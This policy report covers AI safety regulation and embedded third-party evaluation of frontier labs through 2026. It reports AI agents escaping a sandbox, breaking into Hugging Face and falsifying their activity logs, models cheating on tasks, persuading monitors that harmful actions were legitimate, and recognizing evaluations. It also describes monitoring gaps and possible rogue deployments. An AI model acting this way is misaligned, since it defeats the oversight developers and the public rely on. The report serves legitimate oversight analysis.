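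Without audits, it is unclear who would catch a company that broke its framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique from an advocacy group, points out that enforcement depends on news reports, whistleblowers' tips and the suspicions of the state attorney general, who alone can sue. Late amendments also narrowed the protections for whistleblowers, as Winshell (2025) describes in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The new protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, and they exclude contractors. An engineer on another team who notices a danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

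### New York shortens the deadline

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill would have barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a replacement that dropped this rule and was much closer to California's law, and she signed the final version in March 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

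Most of the remaining differences favor the state. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident, starting when it has good reason to believe one has occurred. A company that wants to report on internal use less often than every three months needs the state's agreement. The reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, an agency that already examines banks and insurers.

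*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, says the office can also write rules requiring further reports, including more information after an incident. California's emergency office has no comparable power. New York's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. But New York copied California's definition of a critical safety incident, as did Illinois in a similar law that year, so none of the three laws' definitions covers a stolen model that has not yet hurt anyone.

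### Where Europe goes further

The European Union's AI Act covers many uses of AI, and since August 2025 it has imposed duties on companies that provide general-purpose models in Europe. All of them must keep technical documents that the EU's AI Office can ask to see. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk," which the Act presumes of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider must notify the European Commission of such a model within two weeks, test it, protect it from theft, and assess and reduce the risks it creates. The duty to assess and reduce risks goes beyond disclosure, although the provider still largely decides how much risk is acceptable.

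The EU AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The Commission has assured companies that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Pilots have a stronger guarantee, because they send their reports to NASA rather than to the agency that can take away their licenses.

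The EU's AI Act differs from the American laws mainly in what officials can do next. The Commission, acting through the AI Office, can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the provider to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company does not need permission to release a model, so these powers are closer to the FAA's power to ground an aircraft than to its power to certify one.

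| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
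| Means of checking | Lawsuit by the attorney general | The same, plus rules that require more reports | Demands for documents, evaluation of models |
| Power to restrict a model | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, California's maximum for one violation is 0.005% of revenue. The European maximum is $600 million.

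The EU put the powers to gather information and give orders in the same statute, as Congress did for company accounts in 1933, but it delayed enforcement for a year. Two incidents from that year suggest that a duty to report does not guarantee that companies will report. According to LawAI, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software to programmers. OpenAI has also not said whether it told the AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. LawAI thinks uncertainty about what the duty covers may partly explain this. The Commission could not fine model providers until August, so fear of fines could not have prompted them to report.

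### The first year of SB 53

Small differences over definitions have often held up AI legislation, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of these laws by the Washington think tank CSIS. In California, a definition determined whether the most serious known AI incident of the year had to be reported to the state.

OpenAI's test agents escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face's systems. At a later legislative hearing, on August 10, 2026, Jonathan Snow, a senior official at the Office of Emergency Services, said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) had reached a similar but less certain conclusion in July. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm on a scale that the break-in had not caused. The fourth covers a model that deceives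 its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the risk of a catastrophe has materially increased.

OpenAI had been testing how well its agents could hack, but had not designed the test to provoke an attack on another company. In July it was unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, because the public accounts did not show whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. The state had already given its answer when outside investigators reported in late August that the agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs. SB 53 requires a report only after somebody has established that deception occurred, which outsiders may be unable to do without the report.

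Even if the hack had qualified, OpenAI would not have had to tell the state much. A report needs only a date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and a note on whether it involved internal use. Reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the first yearly summary, with companies' names removed, is not due until January 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee that held the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

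Routine publication has been more useful than incident reporting. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk, and that its framework required special safeguards against deception and sabotage by models at that level. The group said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them. OpenAI disputed the charge. The group could make this comparison only because OpenAI had published both its framework and the model's rating, but it could not go into the company to check which safeguards were running.

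A year after the law passed, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues argue in *Trust but Verify* (Carnegie Endowment, November 2026) that it was a critical first step but should not be the last. Dangers that had been hypothetical are now documented, including models that exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases. California still needs more capable outside evaluators, fuller information about serious incidents, and a plan for AI that takes over AI research. It also has to settle which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks must be, and how officials should sort incident reports. Much of the verification the title refers to therefore does not yet exist. The group behind the report was sympathetic to the law's approach and close to the people it affects. One member has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another Anthropic, and an adviser OpenAI.

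SB 53 was meant to supply evidence for later laws, but the evidence that changed minds in 2026 came mostly from companies' voluntary incident disclosures and from outsiders they gave access to. In August, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend options for mandatory verification, embedded auditors and wider incident reporting (Moses, 2026, in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). On November 18, the state announced its next steps toward mandatory standards (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

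### METR looks inside four companies

The most revealing outside assessment of this period was a voluntary pilot that METR, a nonprofit evaluator, ran in the spring of 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including unreleased ones, and to confidential information about how they used and monitored those models. Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that helped METR negotiate the agreements, says that the companies received private reports and that METR released a single public one, the Frontier Risk Report of May 2026.

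METR wanted to know whether a company could lose control of AI agents working inside it. For that to happen, the agents would have to be able and inclined to act without permission, and the company's monitoring would have to have gaps. METR therefore studied the agents' capabilities, their behavior and the monitoring together.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarizes the main conclusion, that agents inside the companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal "rogue deployment," a group of agents running on their own without people knowing. METR also found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks, as Arnold and Llerena recount. One model that was supposed to update a web app took a screenshot of a fake version instead. Such cheating is a warning about the models, and it also makes tests less reliable, since a high score may reflect a trick rather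 than the skill being tested.

The word "plausibly" matters in METR's conclusion because METR was judging what agents could have done, and did not report that a rogue deployment had taken place. METR could test models directly, but it had no right to demand records. It therefore relied on each company for the facts about internal use and monitoring, and could not independently establish that a company had described every internal use of a model. An auditor who samples from files that a manager supplied has the same difficulty. The pilot did not include other developers, such as xAI and the leading Chinese companies.

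Events soon made the conclusion look reasonable. OpenAI later acknowledged detecting irregular activity by its agents in May, the month METR published its findings, and the attack on Hugging Face followed within weeks. The pilot had identified this kind of danger but had not prevented it. Even a good one-time assessment cannot show what agents do after the evaluators leave. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, an article in the newsletter secureainow, cited METR's findings as a reason for Congress to require outside evaluation. In September, the companies began promising evaluators longer and closer access.

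### Amodei asks for an aviation-style regulator

Dario Amodei had supported disclosure laws as a way to learn which binding rules AI needed. In a June 2026 essay, he wrote that the period of relying on disclosure should end. The evidence he stressed most was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability had alarmed security experts that spring. As the model's developer, Anthropic did not need SB 53 to learn what the model could do.

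Amodei took the FAA as the pattern, arguing that AI now resembled cars, airplanes and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill large numbers of people if companies design them badly. Under his proposal, a qualified third party would have to test every model above a set amount of computing power for four dangers:

- help with cyberattacks
- help with biological weapons
- loss of human control over the model
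- automated AI research that could speed up the other three

The government could block or reverse a release if the tests pointed to an unacceptable risk, but only on these four grounds and with protections against political favoritism. Companies would also have to guard their models' weights, hire people to attack their defenses, and promptly report safety incidents in the four areas. Amodei added that a stricter system might become necessary if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, but he did not want to write rules for that yet.

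Aviation is an imperfect comparison because the FAA can check aircraft against detailed standards that engineers have refined over decades of flights and crashes. Nobody had equally settled standards for deciding when an AI model was too likely to escape control, and METR's experience suggested that a model might cheat on the test. But aviation's standards were not settled either when Congress began to require certificates in 1926.

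### The case that binding rules were premature

Many people in the industry had thought even disclosure went too far. In 2025 Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association called California's bill "overly prescriptive and burdensome" and complained that it was not tied to measurable standards. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, urged Hochul to veto New York's bill, according to Route Fifty's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* (2025). Both groups represented companies that would bear the costs. Lekas's point about standards is still fair, and it is a stronger objection to a power to block models than to a duty to describe them.

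OpenAI took a middle position on June 2, 2026, when it published a blueprint for a federal law that would copy the disclosure rules of California, New York and Illinois and override the states' own laws, as the Institute for Security and Technology explains. The plan would have required CAISI to evaluate every frontier model but left the company to decide whether to release it, as in the voluntary agreements of 2024.

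*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey for the American Enterprise Institute, makes a more general argument for patience, that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Some of the best evidence for this view comes from Amodei. After Anthropic wrote safety rules for its own future models, he found that minor requirements could easily take up 95% of the compliance effort, while the rules missed some of the largest risks. A company can rewrite such rules in weeks, but Congress might take years.

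This argument is strong against a long list of required safeguards but weaker against a power to block a model that has failed a test, because officials can change the test without a new statute. It also depends on disclosure revealing the dangers in time, and SB 53 did not require a report of the Hugging Face attack. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both Californian bills, believes that SB 1047 would have covered it, though he has an obvious interest in saying so. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that the vetoed bill would have put state policy about two years ahead. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who had opposed it, said they had no regrets, and Khanna still thought that regulation should be federal.

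Amodei's proposal might not have prevented the attack either. The government tests he proposed would have determined whether a company could release a model, but one of the agents that broke into Hugging Face was built on a model that OpenAI was still testing internally.

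## Since July 2026: outside evaluators inside AI companies

Teams inside OpenAI had seen warning signs for weeks before anyone outside the company knew that its test agents had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI later let METR investigate, but only briefly and within limits.

Even after the attack, Apollo Research had just three days to test a near-final version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On two of those days, Apollo could read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

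In its case for embedded evaluators, Apollo Research points out that a model can do serious harm while only its developer is using it, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. Models also increasingly recognize tests. When Apollo asked a model called Argon whether it was being evaluated, it wrote "hello evaluators reading my chain-of-thought." Argon misbehaved less than its predecessors, but remarks like this made Apollo less confident that the improvement was real. An evaluator inside the company could read records of the model's ordinary work, where there are fewer signs of a test.

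### The pledges of September

On September 12, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day. Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, publicly supported the idea.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on September 29. This voluntary agreement combines companies' internal controls with outside audits and board review. American public companies have had a similar arrangement for their accounts since 2002, but the law requires it and the PCAOB inspects the auditors. According to Anthropic, the companies in the accord pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. That is a weaker promise than Altman's, because a company can work with auditors without treating them like employees.

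The leaders could agree quickly partly because nobody had yet defined employee-like access. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published the same day, proposed five:

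- Evaluators should be independent and have full editorial control. An AI company should not own them, do other significant business with them or make their pay depend on their findings.
- Each company should admit several organizations with different expertise and let them make their disagreements public.
- Evaluators should disclose their methods, findings and terms of access, and be able to speak directly to the company's board. The company should have a limited time to request redactions, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
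- Companies should not punish evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators need funding that will continue if they reach them.
- Evaluators should have the same access as the senior employees who assess similar risks, including private conversations with staff. The only exceptions should protect data that belongs to customers and other third parties.

More than 100 people signed, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Some signatories worked for METR, Transluce and SecureBio, which had an interest in better terms because they were evaluating these companies or soon would be. These signatories also knew from experience which restrictions cause trouble.

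Apollo Research published its own principles on September 30. It wanted each developer to make specific safety claims, which evaluators would then try to verify or disprove. Like any audit, this approach can miss a danger the company has made no claim about, but Apollo reduced that risk by proposing the claims itself.

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) concentrates on subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the methods that its developers use to align or control it or its successors. Apollo thinks a developer should be able to support four claims before it continues to build frontier models:

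- Training did not reward subversion.
- Demanding tests found no tendency toward it.
- No model attempted it while the company was using the model internally.
- If a model reasoned about subversion, somebody would detect it.

### METR's team at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on October 15 that six METR employees had begun receiving employee-like access. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that the six have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. They can follow a model through training and see how its safeguards work in practice. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk.

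The team cannot see some information, including customer data, legally privileged communications and the architecture of Anthropic's models. Excluding architecture is the most debatable of these restrictions. Anthropic argues that evaluators, who also work with its competitors, might leak information by accident, and that a model's architecture seldom matters much for judging its risks. If it does matter, Anthropic can approve an exception.

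The concern about leaks is reasonable, since METR also works inside OpenAI. The six work under an enforceable contract that separates them from the rest of METR, including researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. But the exception for relevant information has a flaw, because METR may not know enough about the architecture to realize it should ask.

Anthropic sorts evaluators into three levels. At the lowest, Anthropic chooses the information for a narrow study, and the evaluator needs its approval to publish anything. At the middle level, the evaluator sees more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require the evaluator to remove information in agreed categories, such as confidential intellectual property, but the evaluator can say publicly whether it thinks a deletion was justified. METR's team has similar publication rights and the broadest access. Anthropic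 makes the final decision on whether a passage belongs to a category it may redact. It hopes eventually to have several evaluators at METR's level.

All of this depends on a contract that Anthropic chose to sign. Anthropic cites bank examiners as its model, but bank examiners, like nuclear resident inspectors, have access by law.

### What METR has found at Anthropic

Five days after the announcement, METR published a review of the section of Anthropic's August risk report on misalignment in high-stakes settings, where a model might pursue aims its developers did not intend. METR had agreed to the review under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication or delete any passage. Anthropic deleted nothing, and METR said its discussions with Anthropic before publication had not changed its conclusions.

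Anthropic had concluded that its models, as of July 15, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR agreed, but mainly because it thought the models' capabilities were still too limited to cause such harm, not because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training worked well. If METR is right, the risk will grow as the models become more capable, unless the safeguards improve too. METR also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have reliably detected a high risk.

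Part of the problem was a test that Anthropic used to estimate how well a model could avoid the company's internal monitoring. METR considered it a poor substitute for testing the monitoring itself. For example, the test did not cover whether a model could persuade a monitor that a harmful action was legitimate, which models later did in real incidents. METR recommended that Anthropic have people attack its whole monitoring system to look for gaps. It also wanted Anthropic to consider how AI could distort the company's own decisions about safety.

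The private version of the risk report described earlier cases of worrying behavior and how Anthropic's monitoring had responded. After reading about them, METR thought that the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, and that a model was more likely to sabotage safety research in two of the ways the report considered. METR asked Anthropic to publish four of the facts it had left out of the public version. Someone who read only that version would have had too favorable an impression, even though METR shared its overall conclusion.

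On November 5, METR published two studies of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had reported in September that AI led 26% of its research and development, and did none of it entirely autonomously. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk. But METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR can publish that judgment but has no power to make Anthropic act on it.

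In the public version of the other study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions about risk but redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said that some of the redacted material was hard even to describe without revealing it.

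Anthropic's explanation is plausible, because a detailed account of how a leading company uses AI to speed up its research could show competitors how to do the same. Publishing it might worsen the danger METR was studying. But if it is withheld, outsiders must take METR's reasoning largely on trust. Investors trust financial auditors similarly, but the PCAOB checks auditors' work, and AI evaluators have no equivalent body.

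The study also describes a broader right to redact than the one Anthropic had announced. In October, Anthropic said it could ask METR's team to remove information only in agreed categories. METR says that for this assessment, Anthropic could redact "any non-public information." The assessment may have had separate terms, but the difference matters because nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public.

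### SecureBio, Accenture and the question of payment

SecureBio, a biosecurity research organization, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August report. Its earlier review of the February report shows how much an evaluator can learn without working inside the company. Over two months, SecureBio read the unredacted report and 110 pages of additional material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 follow-up questions. SecureBio agreed with the company that Claude Opus 4.6 added a very small but not negligible risk that someone would produce a known chemical or biological weapon. It also agreed that the risk from new kinds of weapons was low but considerably uncertain. Anthropic could have vetoed the earlier review. The company says it will consider giving SecureBio broader access after the current review.

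Anthropic's agreement with Accenture, a large consulting firm, involves far more money. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity to evaluate AI. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. It will examine models' alignment and attack their safeguards to find weaknesses (red-teaming). Anthropic thinks Accenture's experience of how businesses use AI will help it notice risks that researchers might overlook.

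Accenture also sells services built on Anthropic's models. In December 2025, Anthropic announced that the two companies had formed a joint business group and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture employees to use Claude. They are developing products together for banks, hospitals and governments. The partnership appears to break the Forum's condition that evaluators should not do other significant business with a company they examine, and the conflict is similar to Arthur Andersen's at Enron.

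Anthropic defines independence more narrowly, saying that evaluators should hold no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough that it might meet the second requirement. But if Faculty's evaluators published something alarming about Claude, their colleagues would find it harder to sell Claude to clients.

Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work but says the money should in the long run come from the government or from a fund with several contributors. Neither source of funding exists yet. Such a fund would resemble the central one that paid pollution auditors in the Gujarat experiment. 春夏冬 reports that Anthropic is also discussing trials in which METR and other nonprofit evaluators would pay for part of the work themselves. That would protect them from pressure by Anthropic but limit the work to what their donors can afford.

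### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce on November 16. In a statement quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI said the four organizations would receive access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use," depending on what each assessment needed. The table compares two of these pilots with METR's work at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
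|---|---|---|---|
| Time | From October 2026 | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safeguards | Whether models try to subvert human control | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests are good enough |
| Access | About the same as Anthropic's risk assessment team, with exclusions | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests, many past transcripts and safety documents |
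| Redaction | Agreed categories, with Anthropic deciding what falls into them | OpenAI may request deletion of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavorable | OpenAI may request deletion of non-public information; no results on internal-only models |

OpenAI's assessors have different amounts of freedom to choose their questions. Apollo's six staff members will assess essentially the four claims that Apollo proposed in October. METR will search for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but only for that run and with the access that OpenAI has agreed to.

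METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed to another assessment of OpenAI's internal monitoring. An October 2026 review by METR found gaps in the monitoring, and OpenAI then extended the monitoring.

Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. This work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more useful on its own. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but outsiders will learn less from it than from an assessment written for the public.

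Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, gives the most detailed account of its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI must approve the staff who take part, and can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI provides computing power, equipment and office space. Transluce must ask OpenAI for any further access it needs, and will publicly report what it requested and what OpenAI refused. It can take disputes to OpenAI executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

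The most important restriction is that Transluce cannot publish its results on at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, though it can test the model and read its chain of thought. The public will therefore learn only about released models, although the attack on Hugging Face involved an unreleased one. The full findings will go to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which has formal responsibility for safety, but if the committee does nothing, the public may not find out.

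### When OpenAI will not confirm what an employee said

Embedded evaluators can learn a great deal by talking to staff, but Apollo may publish information based on such conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for two days during a training run. Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm this. If OpenAI confirms it, Apollo can include it in its report. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can look for other evidence, such as a two-day gap in the monitoring records. If it finds the gap, it no longer needs to rely on the engineer's statement, although OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential details.

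If Apollo has no access to the records for those two days, it cannot publish what the engineer said. It can say that OpenAI declined to confirm a statement and explain how this limits its conclusions. It might report, for example, that it could not establish whether monitoring had covered the whole run. But readers would not know whether the engineer was mistaken, or whether OpenAI was protecting a legitimate secret or hiding an embarrassing lapse.

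There are good reasons for a rule like this. Employees may misunderstand events outside their own team, and a company should not have to answer in public for every casual remark. A formal confirmation is also stronger evidence than an anonymous engineer's recollection, because OpenAI can't easily disown it.

The rule could also discourage employees from talking. When Apollo asks for confirmation, OpenAI learns what somebody has said, and if only three engineers knew about the monitoring gap, it can probably guess who spoke. Researchers have already lost their jobs over accusations that they shared information with METR. NASA removes pilots' names from their reports for the same reason.

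Apollo's right to explain its limits is therefore an essential part of the agreement. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency." It makes a refusal by OpenAI visible, which gives OpenAI some reason to avoid one. The strength of that incentive depends on whether customers, legislators or journalists take notice when an evaluator reports that it could not reach a conclusion.

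### A claim that needs nearly all the records

Apollo's third claim, that no model attempted subversion during internal use, is especially hard to check with partial access. Suppose a model attempts it in one out of every 100,000 work sessions, and Apollo reads 10,000 sessions chosen at random. The chance that it finds no attempts is

0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

so Apollo would probably find nothing, although a company that runs ten million sessions would have had about 100 attempts.

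Evaluators can do better by concentrating on suspicious sessions, and OpenAI has agreed to show Apollo behavior that its monitoring has flagged. But if a model evaded the monitoring, the attempt would be among the millions of sessions that were not flagged. Apollo therefore needs to test the monitoring as well as read its results, and the fourth claim is partly about that.

### How close the agreements come to the Forum's conditions

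Both companies have admitted several organizations, as the Forum recommended. Anthropic comes closest to meeting the Forum's condition on access. The Forum would allow exceptions only for data belonging to customers and other third parties, but Anthropic also withholds its models' architecture and its own privileged legal communications. OpenAI's pilots are much further from meeting the condition. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

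Both companies still control the publication of confidential evidence. The Forum accepts redactions that protect critical intellectual property, which could cover many of Anthropic's. A right to delete any non-public information, or a complete ban on publishing results about internal models, is harder to reconcile with that exception. OpenAI meets another part of the same condition better, because Transluce can raise concerns directly with the board committee.

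Transluce's decision not to take payment also fits the condition on independence. However, none of the published terms guarantees that an evaluator will keep its access after embarrassing the company. The OpenAI pilots whose length is public last between six weeks and four months, so the company could decline to arrange another. This gives evaluators a reason to be careful about how they criticize it. Financial auditors similarly worry about losing a client, although an unpaid evaluator loses access and influence rather than a fee.

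### Altman's pledge and what OpenAI delivered

The main criticism of OpenAI is that it promised more than it gave. Mowshowitz noted that when OpenAI announced the agreements, it said they fulfilled its commitments under the White House accord but did not mention Altman's pledge of September 12. He considered the claim plausible but thought OpenAI seemed to be retreating from Altman's stronger pledge.

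By early December, Apollo was making a similar complaint from inside the pilot. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports Apollo's view that OpenAI had shown it too little for an embedded assessment to be credible. According to Alex Meinke, who leads Apollo's research, OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training." Researchers at Nightingale, another group, thought the restrictions could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive result.

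OpenAI did not have to admit any outside evaluators, and Mowshowitz, despite his criticism, was glad that it chose credible ones and let them investigate important questions. Starting with small pilots is sensible when neither side has done this before. Giving outsiders access to model checkpoints and source code is a security risk, and a company can learn to manage it with a few people before admitting more. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow their pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but they have not settled the details. If later agreements are much broader, the pilots will look like reasonable preparation.

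Apollo's complaint is still serious, because its four claims are about a model's whole development and use. Someone who sees one part of one model's training might find evidence against the first claim but could not confirm any of the four. People may hear that Apollo spent four months inside OpenAI and wrongly assume it checked everything. Apollo can correct that impression in its two reports, and its early complaint suggests it will.

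Even full access would not guarantee useful results. At Anthropic, for example, METR saw a large amount of confidential evidence about how fast AI was accelerating research, but much of what Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations. According to METR, researchers at both organizations remained significantly uncertain about it. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that evaluators' access to companies produces something useful.

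## Late 2026: proposals to give AI monitors legal powers

Apollo could complain publicly about its narrow access at OpenAI, but OpenAI had no legal duty to widen it. In the second half of 2026, members of Congress, AI companies and policy writers proposed giving monitors a right to see inside AI companies, and giving somebody the power to act on what the monitors find. The proposals differ mainly over who employs the monitor, and over whether a company must show that a model is safe or the government must show that it is dangerous.

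None of these proposals was law on December 4, 2026. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would require the Department of Energy to test the most powerful models before their developers could release them. Developers that refused would face steep daily fines (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). The two senators were still pressing for a vote a year later (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

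### Licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

On July 23, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four cosponsors. They took it from a much longer draft, the Great American AI Act, which had appeared seven weeks earlier, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) puts its heaviest duties on developers that, over three years, took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI. Each would have to hire an independent verification organization, a private assessor licensed by a new under secretary in the Commerce Department. To get a license, an assessor would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and explain how it would assess developers. It would lose the license if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless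 it had reported the weakness and the developer had failed to fix it.

The verifier would judge whether, with the company's precautions in place, a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident would have to involve the model helping with weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escaping control. A very useful model could therefore pass with a level of risk at which a less useful one would fail.

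On request, the company would have to provide unredacted records and access to its systems and staff, including for models it used only internally. The verifier could not compel access itself, but a company that refused would face a penalty of up to $1 million a day, and the attorney general could ask a court to order it to cooperate. METR and Apollo can rely only on their contracts with companies for access.

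At least every six months, the verifier would send its report to the company and the under secretary at the same time, so the company could not redact the version officials read. The company could redact the public version, but the attorney general, or a state attorney general who had joined the scheme, could challenge a redaction as too broad.

The bill would also close a gap in the state disclosure laws. Developers would have 72 hours to report unauthorized access to a model's weights or loss of control of a model, even if nobody had been hurt.

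The developer would choose its own verifier and presumably pay it, as companies do in financial audit. The conflict of interest could be worse here, because so few developers are large enough to need a verifier that losing one client might cost a verifier most of its income. The bill calls for rules on conflicts of interest and a yearly report to Congress on whether verifiers are independent. It also protects verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes unless a victim proves willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, whereas the Securities Act of 1933 put the burden of proof on the accountant. Few organizations would accept the work if one missed danger could bankrupt them, but with this immunity, the main penalty for careless work would be losing their license.

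A more basic weakness is that a company might not have to fix the problems the verifier finds. The company would have 14 days to describe what it had done or planned to do about the recommendations, and the verifier would then give an opinion on whether that was enough. The bill penalizes a company for withholding records but not for rejecting a recommendation, and it leaves the under secretary to write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory. Unless those rules were strict, a company could leave a serious danger uncorrected as long as it was not imminent.

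The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* defends using private verifiers on the ground that adequate tests don't exist yet. If so, several organizations trying different methods may make faster progress than one agency. But someone in government would still have to judge those methods, and *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* criticizes how little the bill does to set up the office responsible. The under secretary's post appears only in a definition, and developers' fees would cover the cost of a register but not of licensing verifiers.

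### From a verifier's warning to a stop order

Under section 8 of the July bill, the secretary of commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. Suppose a verifier reaches that conclusion about a model on March 1:

- By March 4, the verifier must refer the matter to the secretary.
- On March 5, the secretary issues a provisional order, which takes effect as soon as the company receives it. The secretary must first give the company a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
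- By March 15, the company can request a hearing, at which the secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
- By April 14, the secretary must decide the outcome, although a hearing officer may conduct the hearing.
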